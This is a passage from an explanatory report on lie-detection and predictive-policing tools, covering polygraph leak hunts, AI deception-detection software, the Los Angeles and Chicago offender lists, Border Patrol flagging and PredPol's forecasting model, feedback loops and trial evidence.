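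The threat of a polygraph test can also deter lawful conduct. When federal agencies began using polygraphs to look for leaks in 2025, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that contractors with security clearances were avoiding journalists in case they were asked about such contacts in their next test.

### Polygraphs in leak investigations, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ordered her department to ask about unauthorised communication with the media and nonprofit organisations in every polygraph test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025). By April the FBI and the Defense Department were also using polygraphs to look for leakers, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). In November 2026 the Justice Department threatened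 its own top officials with lie-detector tests, according to McHardy's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026).

The one-in-200 figure does not apply directly to these tests. The National Research Council thought far more employees disclose classified information than spy, and if only a few people knew a secret, testing them resembles an ordinary investigation of suspects.

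The Pentagon's tests in the summer of 2026 were of that sort. After news reports revealed classified details of American weapons stocks, investigators tested several dozen people, including some of the military's highest-ranking officers. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that about 50 came from the Joint Staff alone. Two officials told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaking (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026).

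At the council's sensitive setting, about eight of 50 innocent people would have failed. If nobody did, the examiners probably used something closer to the lenient setting, at which a guilty person passes four times out of five. The clean results are therefore only weak evidence that none of those tested was the source.

Politicians on both sides have treated the test inconsistently. In spring 2025 the White House temporarily stopped the Pentagon's leak tests after a political appointee there complained that he and his team might have to take one, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In December three House Democrats, Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), criticised Homeland Security's routine leak tests. But in the same letter they cited a failed polygraph as a reason to doubt that the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency was fit for his job. He had also sought access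 to secrets that they said he did not need. On the council's reasoning, the failed test was at most a reason to investigate him.

### Software that reads faces and voices

In 2003 the National Research Council also considered techniques that look for deception in facial expressions and voice quality. None had outperformed the polygraph. The council added that its arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so a newer machine would have to be much more accurate to avoid the same problem.

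Many of the newer systems assume that a face shows what a person feels. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed the research on that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people reliably make a given expression when they feel a given emotion, and only then. On average, adults scowled less than a third of the time when they were angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. A system can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong about whether the person is angry. More training data cannot fix this if the face alone does not show the emotion, though software that also used the situation and the person's words might do better.

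HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews to employers, reached a similar conclusion about its own product. Its software had scored applicants partly on their facial movements, and in 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces because its research showed that this added little to what it learned from applicants' words. It kept scoring interviews without the facial analysis, which was easy to drop because it had contributed so little.

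The European Union funded a more ambitious system, iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions on a webcam, and software looked for signs of lying in small facial movements. In an early laboratory test with about 30 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie, the software was right about three-quarters of the time. If it were equally accurate on 10,000 real travellers, ten of whom were lying, it would catch seven or eight of the liars and flag about 2,500 honest people. When a reporter for the news site The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019, she answered 16 questions truthfully and it classed four of her answers as lies.

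General-purpose AI models have not clearly done better. In 2025 the communication researchers David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published 12 experiments in which a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged recordings of people telling the truth or lying. At its best it was right about 58% of the time. With recordings of interrogations about cheating, it identified 85.8% of liars but only 19.5% of truthful people, because it called most people liars. If one person in 100 were lying, a person it flagged would still have only about a 1% chance of being a liar. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced it, so these results may not hold for current models.

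### Why the broad definition matters

The 1988 Act defines a lie detector mainly by its purpose. The definition covers the polygraph, the voice stress analyser and any similar mechanical or electrical device whose results someone uses to give an opinion on a person's honesty. An employer who uses AI to score applicants' honesty from video therefore risks breaking the Act, even though such software did not exist in 1988. The Act's exemptions for private employers would not help, because they cover only the polygraph.

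Massachusetts has a similar law, which also covers written examinations and requires employers to state applicants' rights on the application form. In 2023 a job applicant, Brendan Baker, sued the pharmacy chain CVS under it. He alleged that CVS had used HireVue interviews, together with software that analysed facial expressions, to assess applicants' integrity, and that its application form lacked the required notice. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024, and the parties then settled, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

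A program that scores honesty is probably a lie detector under the Act's definition, but one that scores enthusiasm or "cultural fit" from the same video probably is not, even if it is no more valid. An employer could use the second program to reject the same applicants on the same evidence. This gap matters more as vendors claim to measure more traits. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools would probably cover a program that scored enthusiasm, but it does not cover border checks like those iBorderCtrl was built for.

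## Lists of likely offenders in Los Angeles and Chicago

In the 2010s, police in Los Angeles and Chicago used their own records to score people on their risk of involvement in future crime, and kept lists of those with high scores. This is usually called person-based prediction. Like most employment polygraph tests, it is a form of screening, but it tries to predict future events rather than detect lies about past ones. Both departments revised their lists before abandoning them in 2019.

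### How a person got onto the list

Operation LASER, a federally funded programme against gun and gang violence in Los Angeles, began in the Newton area in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the police department's 21 areas by 2018. One part of it sent extra patrols to places with a lot of gun crime. Another part, the Chronic Offender Program, targeted individuals using a points system simple enough to work out by hand. The fullest account of the Chronic Offender Program is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

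Analysts in each area read the day's arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards (notes that officers write after stopping and questioning someone). When a name came up in connection with violence or a gun, they could add up that person's points:

- five points for being a gang member
- five for being on parole or probation
- five for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- five for any violent crime on the person's record
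- one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which staff explained as a field interview connected to a gun

In 2017 the department changed the third and fourth rules to give a person five points for each gun incident and each arrest for violent crime in the past two years. The 12 people with the most points went onto the area's list. Analysts then produced a bulletin on each, with a photograph, home address, vehicles and arrest history, which officers could read at roll call or in their cars. The approved template included a notice that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone could not justify a stop. The area's commander assigned officers to each person. These officers could send the person a letter, check for warrants or parole compliance, or knock on the door, and had to report back every two weeks.

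The points system did not always give the most violent people the highest scores. Under the 2017 rules, a man on probation would have 13 points if police considered him a gang member and had interviewed him three times about guns. A man with two recent arrests for violent crime and nothing else would have 10. Listing someone also gave officers a reason to seek him out, and any interview that followed could earn him another point. This is a small feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data police later use to judge people. The place-prediction software PredPol raises the same problem on a larger scale.

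### What the Inspector General found

Campaigners criticised the programme at a special meeting of the Police Commission, the department's civilian oversight board, in July 2018. The next month the commission ordered its Inspector General, Mark Smith, to review LASER, PredPol and a public opinion survey tool. The department also suspended the chronic offender lists that August, but the public did not learn of this until the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

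Smith's staff visited eight areas and analysed the programme's database, which listed 637 people, 234 of them marked as active. They found that the areas ran the programme in different ways. Five chose people on informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all. In the database, 112 people had no points. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Four sent letters, two did nothing further about the people they listed, and one told patrol officers to try to make contact every day. The written instructions did not define "violent crime" or "gang member", and gave no guidance on arrests that had not led to a conviction.

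The press widely reported that 44% of those listed had either no arrest for violent crime or only one. That figure covers the 255 people whose points the database itemised, not all 637. Of those 255, 34 had no such arrest and 78 had one. The Inspector General's staff inferred the arrests from the points, and since 2017 only arrests in the past two years had earned points, so some of these people may have had older arrests for violent crime. Even so, the programme's designers had said that it would target "violent repeat offenders", and many people's scores did not show that they fitted that description.

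The database did not record race, so the staff looked up the race of the people on the active list and compared the list's racial makeup with that of the people the department had arrested for serious violent crime.

| | Active list | Arrests for serious violent crime, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 53.2% | 49% |
| Black | 30.9% | 34% |
| White | 14.6% | 12% |
| Other | 1.3% | 5% |

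The two columns are close, which is some evidence that the selection did not add racial bias. But the same department made the arrests, so the comparison cannot show whether officers were biased in whom they arrested. Chief Michel Moore said the department's algorithms did not use race, but that does not rule out bias in the arrests either.

For most people the direct effects seem to have been limited. Almost 30% had no follow-up recorded, and when officers tried to make contact or check on parole, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The Los Angeles Inspector General connected one complaint and one use of force to the programme. A few practices were more worrying. For example, one area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person without making clear that the officers needed independent legal grounds. The records were also poor. For about half of the recorded events,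 staff could not tell whether the list had prompted them. Nobody had noted when people joined or left the list, and 42 of the 101 bulletins staff looked for were missing. Records this incomplete could hide harm and could not show any benefit.

### From suspension to cancellation

During the suspension the department drafted a revised programme. It would list only people with a history of serious violent crime, stop using gang membership and police contacts as criteria, and no longer have to include a set number of people. People would be able to learn that they were listed, appeal and get off the list, and a central office would oversee the areas. The Inspector General welcomed these changes and recommended further controls rather than an end to the programme.

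These changes fixed most of the faults in selection that his staff had found, but they did not show whether listing people reduced violence. The department's main evidence was the Newton pilot, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That result came from Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that had helped to design LASER, and it covered the whole programme, including the extra patrols. The Inspector General knew of no later study. Some areas merely kept track of offenders, and elsewhere the aim had shifted from removing them to deterring them, so that an arrest would now count as a failure rather than a success.

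On 5 April 2019 Moore told the commission in a memo that he would end the chronic offender lists. He wrote that the department would not use programmes that did not produce results, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*. Four days later, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, he defended the idea behind the tools before the commission and resisted pausing PredPol while the department rewrote its rules. Commissioner Dale Bonner compared this to "working on your car as it drives down the highway". The next day the department ended the rest of LASER. Its spokesman said the data was "inconsistent" and the department wanted to reassess it.

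Moore still credited the programmes with the lowest crime rates in years, so the department never accepted that scoring people could not work, and no law stopped it from trying again. In place of the scores, officers went back to using descriptions of suspects and tracking people on parole or recently released from custody. This also meant watching selected people, but a parolee has been through a court, and parole conditions can give officers a legal basis for checks that a points total does not.

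### Chicago's first list

The Chicago police used a statistical model, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, instead of a points sheet. The department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The first version of the Strategic Subject List, in 2013, was meant to predict who would be murdered, not who would kill. Researchers had found that homicide victims cluster in social networks, so the model counted how often police had arrested a person together with a future homicide victim or one of that victim's associates. A person's estimated risk was higher if these links were more numerous or more recent.

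The department chose 426 people, mostly by score but with some changes by its own staff, and sent the names to the district commanders. It left commanders to decide what to do with them.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated this version in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The police refused to let the researchers assign people to the list at random, so the researchers relied on some people with similar scores having been left off. From 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, they built a weighted comparison group that closely resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and police contact. They followed both groups for a year.

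People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the matched comparison group. Homicides were falling across the city, but the decline had begun before the list existed. People on the list were 50% more likely to have at least one contact card recorded by officers. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is fragile because it rests on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group.

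Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects, so a forecast of who was in danger had become a source of leads. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped to solve some shootings, but their study counted arrests, not convictions, so it cannot show how many of the nine people arrested were guilty.

The forecast was also weak in absolute terms. Three of the 426 people listed became homicide victims within the year. This rate of 0.7% was 233 times that of the average Chicago resident, but 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were not on the list.

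### Later versions and the Inspector General's findings

The police replied that RAND had studied an early version that had since "evolved greatly", according to Fortune (2016). The department was indeed on version 5 by the time RAND published, which shows how revising a system can make evaluations of it outdated. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) records that neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5, although the police had a federal grant extension partly for that purpose.

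The revisions in the two cities can be set side by side.

| Revision | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2017 | Points for each recent violent arrest and gun incident | Points for gang membership and police contacts |
| Los Angeles, proposed 2018–2019 | Serious violence only; notice, appeal and central oversight | No evidence that listing people reduced violence |
| Chicago, version 5, in use by 2016 | Eight attributes, including age, arrests, gang affiliation and being shot, in place of co-arrest links | Arrests counted even without a conviction |
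| Chicago, version 6, 2019 | Gang affiliation and drug arrests removed; risk tiers in place of scores | Arrests counted even without a conviction; one rating for victims and offenders |

The later Chicago versions scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not for violence. By July 2018 they covered 399,412 people. Someone arrested for a driving offence could have a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests could not, because the police had no identification number for people who were only victims. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person who stayed out of trouble during that time kept the old score.

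Some of the faults came from how the department used the scores rather than from the model. Every sworn officer could see the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for 16.3%. Staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff, the prosecutors and the mayor's office had all received scores. The main official use was a programme of home visits to warn people about violence and offer them services. People who received a visit could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had never been convicted.

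The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that any future programme have current data, training, access controls and a distinction between arrests and convictions. Neither the Chicago nor the Los Angeles Inspector General concluded that the task was impossible. But the Chicago police had already ended their programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal money ran out. They had no plan to pay for it and had never obtained the model from the university.

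### The case for the lists

The lists had a serious rationale, because a small share of people commit most violent crime and suffer much of it. Concentrating on them should therefore prevent more harm than spreading officers evenly. In 2016 Chicago's police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said that 1,400 people drove the city's gun violence. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment* contrasts that number with the hundreds of thousands of people who had scores.

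The police also claimed the list was accurate, saying it included three out of four shooting victims in 2016 and 80% of the people arrested over shootings. Chicago magazine pointed out that nobody outside the department could check this. The figures also mean little unless we know how long the list was. RAND researchers had found that 79% of homicide victims in 2013–14 had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a recent arrest might include most victims without any scoring.

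The model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This would be a large improvement on version 1, but 71% of the predictions would still be wrong. If the developers counted arrests as involvement, some predictions may have come true because officers used the list to look for suspects.

There is also good evidence for one use of such knowledge, focused deterrence, in which police and their partners approach small groups of active offenders, warn them of specific consequences and offer help. Saunders and colleagues note that a review of earlier studies found the approach promising for reducing violence. But in those studies police and community members picked the people by hand, and researchers mostly measured crime in the whole community, not what happened to the individuals.

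Neither police department applied focused deterrence consistently. In Chicago's pilot, only one of 22 districts sent notification letters offering services, and the letters reached fewer than 5% of the people listed. At more than two-thirds of the management presentations that RAND's team observed, nobody mentioned the list. In Los Angeles, half of the areas that the Inspector General's staff visited sent no letters. The evidence for focused deterrence therefore does little to support the lists as police used them, and the lists' failure is only weak evidence that focused deterrence doesn't work.

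Later research suggests that some of the prediction problem can be fixed. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot. They predicted who would be shot rather than who would be arrested because arrests partly reflect where police look. Although the police records were biased, the model accurately captured differences in risk between demographic groups.

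Still, 87% of those 500 people were not shot, and whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chicago trial with 2,456 participants in which both an algorithm and human referrals identified men at very high risk. The programme offered them an 18-month job and therapy. A man wrongly flagged there gets an offer he needed less than others did, whereas the same error on a police list can bring officers to his door. A city could therefore keep the model but forbid its use for enforcement, a form of conditional deployment. This would work only if the restriction held in practice, and in Chicago officers turned version 1's list of potential victims into a list of suspects within a year.

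### Border Patrol and the flagged drivers

After the two cities dropped their lists, the US Border Patrol expanded a related practice. It began a programme against smuggling and illegal crossings about a decade ago and has widened it over the past five years, according to the Associated Press' *Border Patrol is monitoring US drivers*. Roadside cameras, some hidden in ordinary traffic equipment, record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025) reported that agents had stopped and searched people as a result, and arrested some of them.

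Predictive policing now also draws on financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington state and Texas. They analyse financial activity and other records, then pass names to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime. In May 2026 a Montana officer pulled over Kyle Olson and told him his number plate was partly obstructed. Olson learned the real reason only from a document that came out in his criminal case. An agent had seen financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026).

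Olson did have cannabis in the car, which he said he was taking home from the licensed California farm where he worked. The flag was correct in that sense, and the agency defends the work as a sensible way to find criminals. But one correct flag does not show how many are wrong, and the known cases are a biased sample. Drivers whom police search and charge may obtain the records through the courts, while those released after a search have no court case and probably believe the stop was about a number plate.

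This secrecy makes the programme harder to reform than the lists in Los Angeles and Chicago, where inspectors could count the people listed and compare the scores with arrest records. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reports that Border Patrol's parent agency has refused to explain how it obtained the financial records, and calls on Congress to intervene. Senator Edward Markey had already demanded details of the plate readers in November 2025, and other lawmakers questioned the programme's legality. The European Union bans some predictions of individual offending based on profiling alone, but no comparable federal law covers Border Patrol's flags.

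## PredPol and the mapping of future crime

PredPol was software that forecast where crimes would happen, not who would commit them. The Los Angeles police began using it in their Foothill area in 2011, the year they started Operation LASER, and later made it available across the city. About 50 police departments used it by 2019, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. A wrong forecast sent a patrol car to a street where no crime was about to happen, rather than putting someone's name on a list. The harm depended on how officers treated the people there.

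### From crime reports to boxes on a map

The formula comes from the study of earthquakes. Aftershocks are likely for a while after a tremor, and thieves often return to a street they have recently hit. Statisticians call this kind of model a self-exciting point process, because each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the version they tested with the police. Two of them had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. They divided each police division into boxes 150 metres square and gave every box n an expected crime rate at time t:

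λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the number of crimes a day that the model expects in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the box's background rate, which is high if police recorded a lot of crime there over the past year.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same box, and Σ adds up the effects of all of them.
- θ is the average number of follow-up crimes that each crime triggers.
- ω sets how quickly that effect fades.

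Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a new burglary raises the expected rate by 0.03, to 0.05. The rate falls to about 0.035 after a week and is almost back to 0.02 after a month.

The software estimated μ, θ and ω from the previous 365 days of records. It calculated how likely each crime was to be a follow-up to an earlier one, used those likelihoods to recalculate the three values, and repeated both steps until the values stopped changing. At four each morning it ranked all the boxes in a division. Officers received a printed map of the top 20 for their 12-hour shift, with instructions to "get in the box" whenever they were free.

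PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company presented this limit as a protection against racial profiling. But the data covered only crimes that police knew about.

### How equal districts drift apart

Suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B because they used to patrol A more. Patrols find ten crimes a month in total, wherever they go. The table shows the records after ten months under three arrangements.

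| Arrangement | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrol in proportion to the records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Police send every patrol to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Police patrol in proportion, and residents also report ten crimes a month in each district | 216 | 184 | 54% |

In the first arrangement, A gets 60% of the patrols, so officers find six crimes there and four in B. The records become 66 and 44, which is still 60 to 40, so the next month's patrols follow the same split and the police never learn that the districts are equal. In the second, all ten new crimes come from A, so the records become 70 and 40, then 80 and 40, and the gap keeps growing. A list of the top 20 boxes resembles the second arrangement, because a box just below the cut gets no directed patrol.

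Residents' reports bring the split back towards even, because they do not depend on where the police are. The strength of the feedback loop therefore depends on what proportion of the records come from patrols, and much of the argument over PredPol has been about this.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known demonstration, *To predict and serve?* (2016), examined illegal drug use, a crime that victims seldom report. Kristian Lum and William Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population of Oakland, California, to estimate where people used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

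Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug crime records to see which parts of the city it would have targeted on each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In another simulation, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and they fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between predicted crime in the targeted areas and in the rest of the city kept growing.

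PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered a related objection, that the company used crime reports and not arrests, by pointing out that the Oakland data were crime reports too. This is correct, but drug offences are usually reported by police officers, while stolen cars are reported by their owners. The Oakland simulation is therefore strong evidence about what the algorithm would do with drug records, but much weaker evidence about burglary and car theft, the crimes the Los Angeles police used it for.

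In effect, the company defends its software on the condition that police forecast only crimes that victims report. It did not always apply this condition strictly. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the software also forecast gun crime, which police often discover through their own stops and searches.

### A correction and the records it requires

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the feedback loop mathematically. They represented crime records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day they drew a ball to decide which district an officer would visit, and added a ball of that colour if the officer found a crime.

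Predictive policing can be modeled as an urn of balls, each standing for a district. A ball drawn at random decides which district an officer visits, and another ball for that district is added if the officer finds crime there. If two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits between them is random, and its odds depend only on how many balls each district has at the start. The result is worse if the rates differ. An officer who finds crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B eventually visits only B.

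Reports from residents reduce the error but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues compared the Oakland neighbourhood with the most recorded drug crime to one picked at random. By their estimates of drug use, the first should have received 61% of patrols. The model sent it all of them when it learned only from what officers found. With equal weight on residents' reports, their formula gives it about 66%.

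Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find in each district, in proportion to how much they patrol it. In the example, A gets 60% of the patrols, so the police keep only 40% of the six crimes they find there, an average of 2.4. B gets 40%, so they keep 60% of the four crimes there, which is also 2.4. The districts are equal in the new data, and the old imbalance gradually matters less. In simulations with this correction, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated widely around the true ratio. The correction changes only the records that go into the software.

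To apply the correction, a police department would need to know which crimes its own officers discovered and where they had been. Plainfield's crime reports did not record whether an officer or a member of the public had first reported the crime. Los Angeles had two systems for tracking time in PredPol boxes, and for one area they differed by a factor of four. The correction also assumes that the remaining records follow true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues concede that it may stop working if they do not. Only 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States told the police, according to a 2019 federal report, and white victims were less likely to do so than black or Hispanic victims. Discarding patrol data cannot restore the crimes that nobody reported. Police with good enough records could therefore repair the feedback loop, which is a flaw in how the system was built, but uneven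 reporting is closer to a flaw in the task itself.

### Trials and checks

Forecasts made from imperfect records may still help prevent crime. Mohler and colleagues tested this in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds of map. In two divisions of the Kent police in England, the researchers compared forecasts but sent no patrols, so those results show only how accurate the forecasts were.

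The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes when police were not acting on that set of forecasts.

| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Map of the past week's crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted crime clearly better than the analysts did, but more than nine crimes in ten happened outside the areas it flagged. Some of its advantage may have come simply from using a full year of records, since the Los Angeles analysts relied mostly on recent incidents.

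On days when officers used the algorithm's maps, more patrol time in the boxes was associated with less crime across the division. At average patrol levels, the estimated reduction was 4.3 crimes a week, or 7.4%, compared with no patrols in the boxes. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers have less free time on days with many emergency calls, so part of the association may arise because low crime leaves more time for patrols.

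Official summaries have overstated the result. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of crime programmes, presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant gain over analysts. In a later paper, two of PredPol's founders wrote that their estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. The difference between the estimated effects of the algorithm and the analysts is smaller than its own standard error.

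In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial with a statistical model they had built themselves, so it did not test PredPol's formula. Three districts received maps of blocks with a high predicted risk of property crime, and three others used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the predictive maps reduced crime more than the ordinary ones.

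The Shreveport trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and police carried it out unevenly. Monthly planning meetings never took place, and officers' hours fell by more than 60%. In the two districts whose commander put in the most effort, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, so the effort may have mattered more than the map. *Was the pope to blame?*, a paper on another trial, examines whether property crime in small boxes is too rare for such experiments to detect a real effect. That may be so, but the same problem makes it hard for a police department to find out whether its own programme works.

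Police in Plainfield bought PredPol but almost never used it, so patrols could not have prevented the crimes it predicted. This gave reporters an unusual chance to check its forecasts. For The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), they matched 23,631 predictions from 2018 with police reports. Of the 5,722 predictions of robbery or serious assault, 0.6% came true, compared with 0.1% of burglary predictions.

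These figures are low partly because there were few crimes to predict. Plainfield recorded only 139 robberies and serious assaults in the period, so even if a different box had anticipated each one, only about 2.4% of the predictions would have come true. The more useful measure is the share of targeted crimes that the software anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not calculate how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have anticipated.

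### Eight years without a measured effect

In 2019 the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General tried to assess what PredPol had done for the city. By then the department used it only for car theft and theft from cars. On the department's main dashboard, patrol time in the boxes PredPol flagged rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018, while those crimes fell by 3%. But the dashboard's figures did not match PredPol's own tracking. In the same year, the dashboard had 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area and 9 for Harbor, while PredPol's tracking had 901 and 373. The office decided it could not draw a conclusion.

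Officers also used the boxes differently than they had in the trial, when stops averaged 20 minutes. In January 2019 visits averaged about three minutes, and 74% lasted less than one. The comparison is rough, because officers logged their own stops in the trial, while PredPol's later system tracked vehicles automatically and counted cars driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits that month, contained a police facility. Such brief visits probably did little harm to residents, as the Inspector General noted, but they also make a large benefit unlikely.

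The review recommended reconciling the data, keeping police buildings out of the boxes and commissioning independent evaluations. Campaigners from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, who had asked for the review, told the department to stop trying to "reform" such programmes. Better tracking data could not answer their objection that the programmes were unjust.

### Arrests by race

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days in the Los Angeles trial. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the algorithm's boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but so did crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

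The trial by Brantingham and colleagues is the only evidence on race from a real deployment that randomly assigned whether the software or analysts chose the boxes. It shows that the software was no worse than the analysts, who also worked from police records. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and it leaves out stops and searches that did not end in an arrest. They also limit the finding to burglary and car crime that victims report, and say that pessimism may be justified if police forecast crimes they have discretion over.

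In an investigation of 38 jurisdictions, The Markup found that PredPol disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, black and Latino residents than the surrounding city or county. Higher reported crime in those neighbourhoods might explain some of this, but residents would still see more police, whatever the reason.

### The evidence for hot-spot policing

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) argues for keeping such tools. The institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, calls place-based prediction a natural extension of hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on the few places where most crime happens. It says hot-spot policing has one of the strongest bodies of evidence in criminology. It wants police to use the tools carefully, confirm that they work and add safeguards, which would be conditional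 deployment.

The premise that crime concentrates in certain places is sound. In Seattle, half of reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks. In a Philadelphia experiment, officers on foot patrolled 60 hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and the hot spots had 23% less crime than comparable places. Research suggests that hot-spot patrols do not push all the crime elsewhere.

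The Philadelphia police found their hot spots without a forecasting algorithm. They ranked places by their crime counts over three years, with more weight on recent years. The evidence for hot-spot policing comes from heavy patrols in stable places and does not show that forecasting improves on such a count. In the Los Angeles trial, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were the same the next day and 62% were the same after 30 days, so it was also mostly finding stable hot spots. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, which dropped the software, told their chief that their own predictions were similar to the software's.

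If a city bans forecasting software but keeps its hot-spot maps, it loses little crime prevention, but residents of heavily patrolled areas may notice little change. Analysts' maps use the same police records and can produce the same feedback loop. Lum and Isaac accept this, but they worry in particular that software makes biased patrols look scientific and lets a police chief avoid justifying them. To make a difference for residents, the city would also have to change its records or what officers do in the mapped areas.

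### Cancellation in Los Angeles and a ban in Santa Cruz

Chief Michel Moore resisted a pause in April 2019, saying that dropping PredPol completely would "disadvantage" officers, Courthouse News reported. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that he announced changes to the programme on 15 October. A week later, Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2019) wrote to the commissioners, demanding that they annul a vote they had taken that day, which it said legitimised PredPol.

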